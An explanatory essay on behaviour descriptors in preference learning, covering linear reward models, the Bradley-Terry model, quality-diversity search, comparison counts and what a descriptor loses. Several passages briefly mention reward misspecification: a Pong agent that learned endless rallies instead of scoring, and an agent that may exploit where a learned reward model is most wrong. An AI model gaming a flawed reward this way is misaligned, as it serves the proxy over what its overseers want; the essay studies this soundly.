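# Behaviour descriptors for learning human preferences: what they compress, what they lose and how to design them

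## What is a behaviour descriptor, and how are preferences learned from one?

A behaviour descriptor is a short vector of numbers that summarises what an agent did. The numbers might measure how close a robot came to a person, how long each foot of a simulated character touched the ground, or how polite a program's written text was.

Such vectors are used in preference learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want a machine to do from their judgements. Typically, a person compares two behaviours and picks the better one, and an algorithm fits a scoring rule to many such choices. The rule's input can be either the raw record of the behaviour or the descriptor. Using the descriptor leaves the algorithm far less to learn, but anything the descriptor omits cannot affect the score.

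Search algorithms that collect many different solutions to one problem also use this kind of vector. The term "behaviour descriptor" is most common in work on these algorithms, while people who study preferences usually say "features".

### A cup, a laptop and three numbers

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past an open laptop. Versions of this scene recur in the research, for example in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) and *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025). The full record of the motion is its trajectory, written ξ, which is the sequence of states the arm passed through and, where researchers record them, its actions. (For a program that writes, the trajectory is the text.) Even a short motion produces a lot of numbers. In *SIRL* (2023), a trajectory of the simulated arm has 21 states, each with 97 values for the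 positions and rotations of the joints and objects, for a total of 2,037 numbers.

Somebody who watches the arm probably cares about very few of them. Suppose three things matter: the distance to the laptop, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup. A function φ takes the trajectory ξ and returns these three numbers, so φ(ξ) is the descriptor and each number is a feature. The function can be quite simple. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a few lines of code compute the cup's orientation by measuring how far the rotation of one link of the arm departs from vertical at each moment and adding up the results.

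Three features are a simplification even for this scene. Merker and colleagues also put a person near the arm, whose distance matters, and an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which don't matter. Hwang and colleagues simulate people who care about up to five features, including the distance to the person's face. Each simulated person likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each feature, and even these crude options give 242 distinct preferences.

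### From a descriptor to a preference

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores a behaviour. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products:

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + w₃φ₃(ξ)

The features are the same for everybody, but each person has their own weights w, which the algorithm has to learn. Here are two invented trajectories and the weights of an invented laptop owner. Distances are in units of 10 cm and tilt in units of 10 degrees, all averaged over the motion.

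| Feature | Trajectory A | Trajectory B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| Height above the table | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Tilt of the cup | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| **Score R** | **−0.25** | **0.75** | |

Trajectory A goes straight past the laptop. B swings wide, a little higher and less steadily, and scores one point more. That does not mean the owner will choose B every time, since people are inconsistent and sometimes inattentive. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the two scores:

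P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A))))

With a difference of 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Doubling all three weights doubles the difference and raises the probability to 88%, so the size of the weights reflects how decisive the person is, while their proportions reflect what the person wants. Merker and colleagues separate the two by capping the length of w at 1 and representing decisiveness with a separate coefficient, β, for each feature. For example, setting β to zero for the tilt represents a person who did not look at the cup when answering.

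A second person worries mainly about spills and gives tilt a weight of −2 instead of −0.5. With the same descriptors, A now scores −1 and B scores −1.5, so the probability of choosing B drops to 38%.

Learning runs this calculation backwards, from choices to weights. Suppose the robot's user is equally likely to be either of these two people before answering any questions, and then picks B. The laptop owner would pick B with probability 0.73 and the spill-averse person with probability 0.38, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the user is the laptop owner rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.38), about 66%. Real systems do the same with a continuous range of possible weights. Learning is slow because a single answer carries at most one bit of information, as Hwang and colleagues note.

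Asking a person to compare two trajectories with identical descriptors reveals nothing about w, because the split is 50% under every possible w. Merker and colleagues therefore select the pair whose answer should reduce the uncertainty about w the most. Because the features are separate, their method can also treat them differently. It starts from demonstrations and checks which features the demonstrator handled consistently. It keeps what the demonstrations revealed about those, discards its estimates for the relevant features the demonstrator neglected, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero. Most of the questions then concern the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions.

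The Bradley-Terry formula is one convention among several. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, tried it first and found that one wrong answer could dramatically reorder their ranking of trajectories. They switched to Thurstone's model, an older, related model that uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. They note that the two often behave similarly in practice, so the choice between them seems to matter less than the choice of features.

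A linear score can express "the lower the better", but it can't express "about 20 cm is right" unless somebody adds a feature that measures how far the value is from 20 cm. Much of what a linear reward model can express therefore depends on the design of φ.

### Features summed over time and features of the whole

The averages in the table are taken over values computed at each moment. Merker and colleagues also compute the features of every state, but they add them along the trajectory, φ(ξ) = Σₜ φ(sₜ). All their trajectories have 21 points, so the sum is 21 times the average. When trajectories vary in length, the sum also depends on the number of points, so a slow motion gets larger totals than a fast one with the same averages.

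Scoring a trajectory as a sum over its moments has a large practical advantage. Each moment has its own reward, w · φ(sₜ), so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and error to collect reward) can train the robot on it. Summing is less convincing as psychology, because it assumes that a person judges every moment separately and then adds up the judgements accurately. Bewley and Lecue, who sum their own features, admit that the case for doing so is mathematical convenience. They point to the peak-end rule, the finding that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. People may also react to what nearly happened, such as a cup that almost tipped over.

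A robot arm that stays 20 cm from the laptop for all 21 steps has the same average distance as one that stays 20.75 cm away for 20 steps and lurches to 5 cm on the last. The minimum distance distinguishes them, but it is a feature of the whole trajectory and can't be calculated by adding up a separate contribution from each step.

Such features are usable when the task is to rank complete motions. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013) divides each motion into three parts and records, among other things, the highest and lowest values of the wrist and elbow coordinates in each part. It also uses a spectrogram of the vertical movement, which shows how abruptly the arm rises and falls. This distinguishes an object that grazes the edge of the table from one that moves smoothly up and over it.

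### Features that carry the reward

Bewley and Lecue credit the popularity of the summed form to Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from observed behaviour, the reward that would explain it. In Abbeel and Ng's motivating example, a driver trades off factors such as the distance to the car in front, the distance to the kerb and to pedestrians, speed, and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights on these factors. They therefore assumed that the driver's reward is linear in known features, with unknown weights, and set out to learn from demonstrations.

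Their central quantity is the feature expectation of a policy. A policy, π, is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and its feature expectation is

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

μ(π) is the average total of each feature that the policy π accumulates, with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later moments count for less. Because the reward is linear in the features, with weights w, the policy's expected reward is w · μ(π). The policy therefore affects its expected reward only through μ(π).

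Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's. The difference between their expected rewards is w · (μ(π) − μ(expert)), which is at most ε times the length of w. If the length of w is at most 1, the learner does at most ε worse than the expert, whatever the weights are. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to identify the true weights. It repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and stops when the margin has shrunk to ε. Some mixture of the policies it has found is then within ε of the expert.

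All of this depends on having the right features. Abbeel and Ng assume that φ is given, and methods that learn from comparisons usually make the same assumption. Merker and colleagues, for example, also start from a set of candidate features. These methods differ in the evidence they use, which includes choices between behaviours, either alongside demonstrations or instead of them.

### Descriptors that record difference

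The second tradition comes from evolutionary computation, where programs improve solutions by random variation and selection. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to a maze's exit may get stuck in a dead end separated from the exit by a wall. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal during selection and favours behaviours unlike those already seen. They found that it did significantly better than searching for the objective in their maze and two-legged walking tasks.

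Novelty search uses the descriptor to measure how different two behaviours are. For the maze, the descriptor could be the robot's final position. Two robots that stop in opposite corners would then be far apart, though neither corner is better.

Quality diversity algorithms bring performance back, but measure it separately from the descriptor. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few dimensions of interest, and the algorithm divides the space of those dimensions into a grid of cells, called the archive. It starts with random solutions and places each in the cell that matches its descriptor. Then it picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the solution in it, runs the copy and measures its performance and descriptor. The copy goes into the cell that matches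 its descriptor if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the solution already there. Otherwise, the algorithm discards the copy.

In the cup example, dividing each of our three features into ten intervals would give 1,000 cells. If speed were the measure of performance, each filled cell would hold the fastest motion found for its combination of features. One cell might hold the fastest motion that passes close to the laptop with the cup low and level, and another the fastest that passes far away with the cup high and tilted. Some cells would stay empty, either because the arm cannot make a motion with those features or because the search did not find one.

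Mouret and Clune tested the idea on, among other things, small neural networks that had to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". The descriptor held a network's connection cost and its modularity, the degree to which it splits into separate parts. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm, a variant of novelty search and random sampling on every measure they used, including the quality of the single best network, which was all the conventional algorithm optimised. Mouret and Clune released these results in a preliminary draft and warned that the data might change.

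Later descriptors follow the same pattern. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the position of the endpoint as the standard descriptor for a flat robot arm, while performance is higher when the joint angles vary less. For walking robots, *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the fraction of time that each foot spends on the ground, so that a robot with a damaged leg has other gaits to use. *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization* (2020) explains that these descriptors capture how a problem is solved and are often unrelated to how well it is solved.

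The two traditions define descriptors in nearly the same way. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) defines the descriptor as a function from solutions to m real numbers. This matches φ, except that the algorithm may have to run a solution before it can measure its descriptor. In both traditions, different behaviours can share a descriptor. The main difference is in how the descriptor is used. A reward model puts a weight on tilt, so that 15 degrees is worse than 5. An archive places the two tilts in different cells without ranking them, and uses a separate measure to decide which solution to keep in each cell.

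A good vector for one purpose can therefore be a poor one for the other. Suppose every sensible way of carrying coffee keeps the cup almost level. Tilt would then be nearly useless for sorting these motions into cells, since they would all land in the same few. It might still deserve the largest weight in the reward, because the person will reject any motion that spills the coffee. Conversely, which foot a robot favours separates its gaits very clearly, but its owner may not care about it.

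## Why summarise behaviour before modelling preferences?

If a robot's policy is a neural network, its weights are already a vector of numbers, so an algorithm could try to learn which weights a person prefers without using a descriptor. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) argue against this in *APRIL* because people judge behaviour, and behaviour can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. For example, a tiny adjustment might make a robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right and travel through a different part of the room for the rest of the run. Two nearly identical networks can therefore deserve very different scores, so a person's opinion of one is a poor guide to their opinion of the other.

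Akrour and colleagues had earlier tried and failed to learn an accurate score over the weights. Their APRIL algorithm searches over the weights, because running the robot requires them, but learns preferences over a descriptor. They had swarm robotics in mind, where the goal concerns the whole swarm. An expert there cannot write down a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can tell which of two runs went better.

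### A descriptor made from sensor readings

Somebody who knew that laptops matter chose the features for the coffee-carrying arm, but APRIL's descriptor requires no such knowledge. A clustering algorithm groups similar moments in the robot's stream of sensor readings and motor commands. One cluster might contain the moments when a wall is close on the left and the robot is turning right. The descriptor of a run is the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster.

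Suppose a run lasts 200 moments. If 100 fall in the first cluster, 60 in the second and 40 in the third, its descriptor is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If a later run enters a situation that fits none of the three, the algorithm adds a fourth cluster, and the first run's descriptor becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0). Old and new runs can therefore still be compared while the robot is discovering what it can do.

In each round of learning, the robot performs a run and the expert says whether it was better than the best one so far. The algorithm then fits a weight to each cluster so that the preferred runs score higher, and picks a new policy to show the expert. The selection rule favours policies that would be valuable if the expert liked them, while allowing for the possibility that the expert still prefers the previous best run.

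Akrour and colleagues tested this on two standard simulated problems. In the first, a car has to reach the top of a mountain. In the second, a controller sets the dose of a cancer drug over 12 months to keep both the tumour and the treatment's toxicity down. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which received a complete expert demonstration at the start.

| | Mountain car | Cancer treatment |
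|---|---|---|
| Weights in the policy network | 37 | 397 |
| Iterations that inverse reinforcement learning needed | 7 on average | 2 |
| Rankings before APRIL caught up | 15 | 15 |

Fifteen one-bit answers provide very little information for learning a network's 397 weights. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser that searched the weights directly, never caught up within the number of iterations tested.

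However, the "expert" was a program that applied a fixed rule, such as preferring the car that reached the top soonest, so the results do not show how well the method works when a person judges inconsistently. Akrour and colleagues also did not run the same preference learner on both the weights and the descriptor. The closest comparison is with CMA-ES, which does not model preferences. The experiments therefore show that a crude descriptor can be good enough, but the main evidence against learning over weights is still the earlier failure.

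### How many answers a preference takes

Another argument for short descriptors is that a preference model with fewer features needs fewer answers to learn from. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call preference learning very inefficient because it tries to determine a continuous function of many variables from binary answers.

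A linear reward model with d features has a weight vector w. If we ignore how decisive the person's choices are, only the direction of w matters, and d − 1 numbers specify it. If each number has a range of 1 and we want it to a precision of 0.05, it has 20 possible values, so there are 20^(d−1) candidate directions. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so at best it halves the remaining candidates, and finding the right one takes about (d − 1) · log₂(20), or 4.32 · (d − 1), comparisons.

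| Numbers in the descriptor | Comparisons, at best |
|---|---|
| 3 (the features of the coffee-carrying arm) | 9 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 4,300 |
| 2,037 (the raw trajectory of the simulated arm in *SIRL*) | 8,800 |

This is a counting estimate, not a theorem about any algorithm. Letting each number range from −1 to 1 would double its possible values and add one comparison per free number (16 instead of 13 for d = 4). More importantly, the count assumes perfect answers to perfectly chosen questions. In the last section, the laptop owner picked the higher-scoring trajectory 73% of the time. An answer that is wrong 27% of the time carries at most 0.16 bits, so if every answer were that noisy, about 80 comparisons would be needed instead of 13.

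The count can also be too high, because it treats every combination of 1,000 weights as equally plausible. If we knew that exactly three of the 1,000 features mattered, but not which three, about 27 bits would identify them and another 9 would specify their weights, making 36 bits instead of 4,300. The length of the vector therefore matters less than the number of different preferences the learner has to consider. A short descriptor is a crude way to reduce that number.

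The rule applies when the aim is to predict a person's choices generally or to reuse the reward in a new situation. Akrour and colleagues note that APRIL always had fewer rankings than clusters, but they wanted only one good policy. They did not need to know all the weights, since many different weightings may favour the same policies.

It also understates the difficulty of learning from the raw trajectory. The distance from a cup to a laptop is not a weighted sum of joint angles, so a linear score on the raw numbers could not express the laptop owner's preference even with unlimited answers. A learner that starts from raw numbers needs a more flexible model, which usually has more parameters to learn than one weight per number. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, call learning a reward directly from sequences of states and actions intractable,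 so they assume a function that first maps these sequences to a few features.

### What has been proved

Theorems support the rough count, but they also need assumptions. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study how many comparisons are needed to rank n objects by a person's preferences. In general, sorting takes about n · log₂(n). They assume that each object has a known position in a d-dimensional space, that the person has an ideal point in that space and prefers whatever is closer to it, and that every answer is consistent with this. A linear score is a special case of this model.

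These assumptions rule out most orderings. The number of possible rankings grows only as n^(2d), so any method needs at least about 2d · log₂(n) comparisons to identify an arbitrary one. For 100 trajectories and three features, this bound is about 40 comparisons, while sorting without a descriptor takes about 660. Jamieson and Nowak give an algorithm that comes close to the bound. It adds the objects one at a time in random order and requests a comparison only if the earlier answers and the known positions do not already determine the result. If all possible rankings are equally likely, it needs on average at most a constant times d · log(n) comparisons. In their simulations with 100 objects and up to 100 dimensions, it never needed more than twice the minimum.

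The saving depends on choosing which pairs to ask about. If the pairs are random, finding the exact ranking of 100 objects with certainty takes nearly all of the 4,950 possible pairs. Some arrangements of n objects, even in two dimensions, also require at least n − 1 questions in the worst case.

Jamieson and Nowak then relaxed the assumption of perfect answers and tested a robust version of their method on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were. With positions in two dimensions, the method used 14.5% of the comparisons and put 31% of the pairs in the wrong order. The two-dimensional positions were inconsistent with people's judgements on 23% of the pairs. Collecting the remaining comparisons would not have removed that part of the error, because it came from the descriptor.

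Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, allow for noise from the start. They assume that the reward is linear in d known, fixed features, that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the features and weights are bounded. After n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

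C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant that depends on the bounds. If d is large, a thousand features therefore need about as many times more comparisons as they outnumber the features of a shorter descriptor. Precision is also much more expensive than in the noiseless count. There, halving the error with four features cost three more comparisons. Here it takes four times as many.

This formula weights the error in each direction by how much the compared behaviours differed in that direction. If every pair had the same tilt, the estimate of the weight on tilt could be badly wrong without violating the bound. Such an error matters when a robot acts on the estimate. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four actions in which picking the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Their remedy is to be pessimistic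 about actions that the data cover poorly. If the data cover the best policy reasonably well, the pessimistic version's loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Both results give better guarantees when d is small, but only because they assume the features are given and correct. A descriptor with one feature would have the best guarantee, but it would be useless for modelling anyone who cared about something that feature doesn't measure.

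### Learning without designed features

Christiano, Leike and colleagues make the best-known case against designing features in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They present their work partly as a departure from APRIL and its successor, which they say relied on hand-coded features in small problems. This is a little unfair to APRIL, whose clusters came from the data. Their own reward model was a neural network that computed a reward for each moment from the agent's observations and actions. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The network learned to predict these choices from the difference between the two clips' total rewards, while the agent trained on the network's current output and supplied new clips.

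| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but failure on the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips with upright landings |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
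| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | about 1,300 | Mostly successful, with confusion when the background changed |

Nobody had to define a backflip, and it is hard to see how a designer would have defined one. These counts undermine the strong claim that preferences cannot be learned without a designed descriptor. They also show that the number of comparisons is a poor measure of human effort. Christiano and colleagues used about a hundred times as many comparisons as APRIL and its successor, but less than ten times as much human time, because a short clip takes only a few seconds to judge.

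Christiano and colleagues note that the true rewards in the robotics tasks were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, at most quadratic in the features. Somebody had already described these tasks in convenient quantities, so the results are less remarkable than the phrase "no designed features" suggests. In the Atari games, where the reward model worked from the last four frames, the researchers used about eight times as many comparisons and got less consistent results. This fits the statistical argument, but it's weak evidence because the games are also harder to play.

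The coverage problem appeared here too. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, so it played endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

Nine years on, the comparison counts are mainly of historical interest, but the basic design is still used. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, keeps the neural reward model and the same way of fitting it. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) does too. Akrour was also the first author of APRIL, and so has worked on both sides of this dispute.

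Researchers now get more out of each answer. Newer methods usually let the agent explore before anyone gives feedback, and they choose the questions more carefully. PB² trains three agents at once and rewards two of them for behaving in recognisably different ways, as long as they still do well on the current reward model. The person then compares behaviours that are easy to tell apart. In a two-dimensional navigation task, PB² scored −211 on average after four comparisons, against −406 for QPA, a strong single-agent method (higher is better). After ten comparisons, their scores were about the same.

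Needing ten comparisons instead of 700 is weak evidence against descriptors, because the agent in this task is a point on a plane, and its position is already a descriptor with two numbers. The results on simulated walking robots are more informative. Driss and colleagues used a simulated teacher that answered at random whenever two clips had nearly equal true rewards. On one of the walking tasks, with this confusion at its highest level, PB² scored about 750 and QPA about 400. A random answer carries no information, so avoiding near-ties saves comparisons whether or not anybody has designed features. All of these results come from simulated teachers, so we don't yet know how much of this advantage would remain with human ones.

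### The last layer as a descriptor

Defenders of descriptors can rightly reply that a neural reward model also contains one. Its last layer typically multiplies a vector of numbers by a vector of weights and adds up the products, which is the formula R = w · φ again, except that the earlier layers compute φ and nobody chose what its components mean. If the model adds up rewards over a clip, as Christiano and colleagues' does, its descriptor is the sum of the φ vectors over that clip.

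On this view, the two sides disagree about where φ should come from and what data should be used to learn it. Language models are the clearest case. Zhu and colleagues say that φ usually comes from taking a pretrained model and removing its last layer. The model has already learned the features from an enormous amount of ordinary text, so human comparisons are needed only to learn the weights. The final vector may be long, but Zhu and colleagues add that the features of meaningful text usually lie on a low-dimensional surface. If so, there is less to learn than the vector's length suggests, as when only three features out of 1,000 mattered.

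Other data can serve the same purpose outside language. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) uses agents already trained in an environment with people in it. A preference predictor needed less data when it used what these agents had learned about the people's preferences. The environments were simple, however, and the paper leaves training an agent on the predictor to future work.

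The reply doesn't work equally well in every case. The model used by Christiano and colleagues does contain a descriptor, but they fitted their reward networks to comparisons alone, so both φ and w had to be learned from the same few hundred or few thousand answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model trained on human rankings, is a mixed case because it started from pretrained features and then continued to adjust them during reward learning. Zhu and colleagues hold φ fixed to keep the analysis simple, so their bound does not directly cover this practice.

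The last layer can be called a descriptor, but it differs from a designed one. A designer can read the weight on "distance to the laptop" and notice that it has the wrong sign, which is much harder with component 512 of a hidden layer. The designer also decides in advance what can affect the score, whereas a learned φ may include things that nobody would have thought of, some useful and some accidents of the training data.

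In practice, I would expect the choice to depend mostly on how many answers are available for each preference, and from whom.

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took them roughly 35 to 60 minutes. That is reasonable if everybody wants the same thing from the robot, because one set of answers serves them all, but it is a lot to ask of each new user for each new task, especially when a physical arm has to perform the motions. Palan and colleagues wanted a separate reward for each person, and assumed a linear score on given features so that they could ask fewer questions. In their study, 15 people each trained a real robot arm on a reaching task in about half an hour, using demonstrations as well as comparisons. With the three features of the coffee example, the estimate is only about 55 comparisons, even if the answers are as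 noisy as the laptop owner's, provided those three features are the right ones.

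## What information does a descriptor lose?

Two trajectories with the same descriptor get the same score from every reward model that takes only the descriptor as input, whether the model is a weighted sum or a neural network. Even if a person always prefers one of them, the model will predict a 50% chance that they choose it, however many answers it is trained on. The lost information matters only if the person cares about the difference between the two trajectories.

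### Sufficient descriptors

A descriptor is sufficient for a person if it keeps everything their preferences depend on. That is, the person must be indifferent between any two behaviours ξ and ξ′ with the same descriptor, φ(ξ) = φ(ξ′). The person's true score is then a function of the descriptor.

Whether a descriptor is sufficient depends on the person and the task. Laptop distance, height and tilt are enough for the laptop owner in the coffee example, but not for somebody who also minds how close the arm comes to their face. If every motion under consideration keeps the cup equally level, leaving tilt out of the descriptor loses nothing, even for a person who hates spills. That descriptor may become insufficient when the robot learns a new way to move.

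Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, set a stricter standard. They assume that a person judges behaviour through a representation of their own, φ_H, and they want the robot's representation, φ_R, to contain all of it. Their measure of what is missing is

min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖²

where F is a matrix and the sum covers all possible sequences of states. They add a penalty for each dimension of φ_R, to keep irrelevant numbers out. If the error is zero, any linear reward on the person's features is also a linear reward on the robot's, since w · φ_H = (Fw) · φ_R. One descriptor then works for every task in which the person uses those features. For a single task this is more than necessary, because it includes features to which the person currently gives no weight.

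Nobody can observe φ_H directly. After reviewing over 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect the two representations to match by themselves, and unrealistic to specify in advance every feature that may matter to a person.

### Relevance and variance

Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, since the raw trajectory is sufficient for anybody whose preferences depend only on what it records. The hard part is to keep what is relevant and little else. Ding and colleagues express this trade-off with the information bottleneck, which chooses the descriptor that minimises

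I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; Y)

X is the raw behaviour, Z is the descriptor and Y is what the descriptor should predict. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The first term penalises detail, the second rewards predictive value, and β sets their relative weight.

Suppose a robot makes four motions equally often. It passes an apple on the left or the right, with the cup level or tilted. A person accepts the motion if the cup is level and doesn't care on which side the robot passes the apple. With β = 2, the candidate descriptors compare as follows.

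| Descriptor | I(X; Z) | I(Z; Y) | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side of the apple | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tilt | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Side and tilt | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Tilt alone wins. It is a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning that it retains all the information needed to predict Y and nothing more.

In practice, Ding and colleagues limit the number of dimensions to limit I(X; Z), and use prediction accuracy on held-out judgements as a proxy for I(Z; Y). The number of dimensions is only a rough proxy for I(X; Z), because a single real number can in principle encode any amount of information. Their Y is a person's judgement of which behaviours are similar, so a descriptor could predict Y perfectly and still omit something that affects which behaviour the person prefers.

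Without any judgements there is no Y, so methods that learn from unlabelled data need another criterion. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Suppose the arm's sideways position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the cup's tilt has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the two are unrelated. Their variances are 100 and 4, so a one-number PCA descriptor keeps the position, which accounts for 96% of the variance, and discards the tilt. That descriptor is useless for learning the preferences of a person who cares only about spills.

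Recording the position in metres instead reduces its variance to 0.01, so PCA keeps the tilt, even though the robot's behaviour and the person's preferences have not changed. Rescaling both quantities to equal variance removes the dependence on units, but then their variances no longer determine which one PCA keeps. Autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and reconstruct it, have a related problem because the features that help reconstruct a motion may not be the ones the person cares about.

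### A missing feature

Suppose a person's true reward is R = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the distance to the laptop and x₂ is how level the cup stays, both in suitable units. The descriptor keeps only x₁. The person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model.

If two motions have the same x₁ but their x₂ values differ by 3, their true rewards also differ by 3. The person therefore picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%, while the model predicts 50%. If the training data contain many such pairs, the poor predictions at least show that something is wrong.

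The error is harder to notice when the missing feature correlates with one that the descriptor keeps. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ in every training motion, because the robot happens to hold the cup steadier when it swings wide of the laptop. The true reward is then 2x₁ on these motions, so the algorithm fits a weight of 2 and predicts perfectly. The descriptor is also sufficient for these motions by the definition above.

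Then the robot moves to a cramped table, where it can avoid the laptop only by tilting the cup. One motion is better than another by 1 in x₁ and worse by 2 in x₂. The true difference is −1, but the model calculates +2.

| Comparison | Difference in x₁ | Difference in x₂ | True probability | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distance to the laptop | 0 | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Typical training pair | 1 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
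| Cramped table | 1 | −2 | 27% | 88% |

The model now favours the wrong motion with high confidence. More training comparisons of the same kind would only have made the estimate of 2 more precise. Comparisons in which x₁ and x₂ varied separately would have exposed the problem, but only measuring x₂ would solve it.

### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much a missing feature could cost. In their setting, a learner tries to imitate a teacher. The true reward of a state is w* · φ(s), with the weights scaled so that ‖w*‖ = 1. The learner doesn't see φ(s), only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix. In the simplest case A just drops some of the features. The teaching risk is

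ρ(A; w*) = max { w* · v : Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }

Here v is a change in the true features that the learner cannot see. The teaching risk is the largest gain in reward that such a change of length 1 can produce, and it lies between 0 and 1.

In the two-feature example, A = (1 0), so the invisible changes are those in x₂ alone. Scaling the weights (1, 1) to length 1 gives (1/√2, 1/√2). The best invisible change is v = (0, 1), so the teaching risk is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The risk would be 0 for a person who cared only about x₁ and 1 for a person who cared only about x₂.

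Now suppose the learner finds a policy that matches the teacher's in every feature total the learner can see. The difference in true reward is then at most

ρ(A; w*) · ‖μ(teacher) − μ(learner)‖

where μ is the vector of feature expectations from Abbeel and Ng. If we treat the two motions with equal x₁ as policies, the distance between them is 3 and the bound is 2.12. This is exactly the true gap, because a difference of 3 becomes 3/√2 after scaling the weights. If the learner matches the visible totals only approximately, to within ε, the bound becomes ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · D. D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a change at right angles to the invisible ones.

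In one of their examples, an agent moves along a row of five cells whose rewards rise from negative on the left to positive on the right, and the learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between the last two cells. The worst policy is its mirror image at the left-hand end, which looks identical to the learner. A perfect demonstration can therefore teach an imitating learner the worst policy. The teacher gets a better guarantee by demonstrating a mediocre policy that alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, because its mirror image is less harmful.

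However, teaching risk is a worst-case measure. Haug and colleagues gave learners random matrices A in a grid world with 100 true features. The learners' results varied less when teaching risk was low, but many did well even when it was fairly high, especially when later rewards counted almost as much as early ones. In that case, a learner only needed to know where some of the reward was.

Calculating teaching risk requires w*, which the algorithm is meant to learn. Teaching risk also doesn't cover the mistake on the cramped table, where the visible feature differed and the model gave it the wrong weight. An agent that optimises such a model may seek out the cases where the model is most wrong, as the next section explains.

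### Lost order

A descriptor can include every relevant quantity and still lose the order in which things happened. Suppose one motion passes through distances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 cm from a laptop, and another passes through the same distances in reverse. The distances add up to 100 cm in both cases, so a descriptor that sums them can't distinguish the two motions. A person might well prefer the second, which ends at a safe distance.

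*Subjective functions* (2025) collects several findings from psychology of similar preferences for other kinds of experience. People prefer payments that rise over time, in one study even when the total was lower, and they prefer decreasing discomfort to increasing discomfort. Discounting makes the mismatch worse because it gives later moments less weight. Fitting these preferences would require a negative discount rate.

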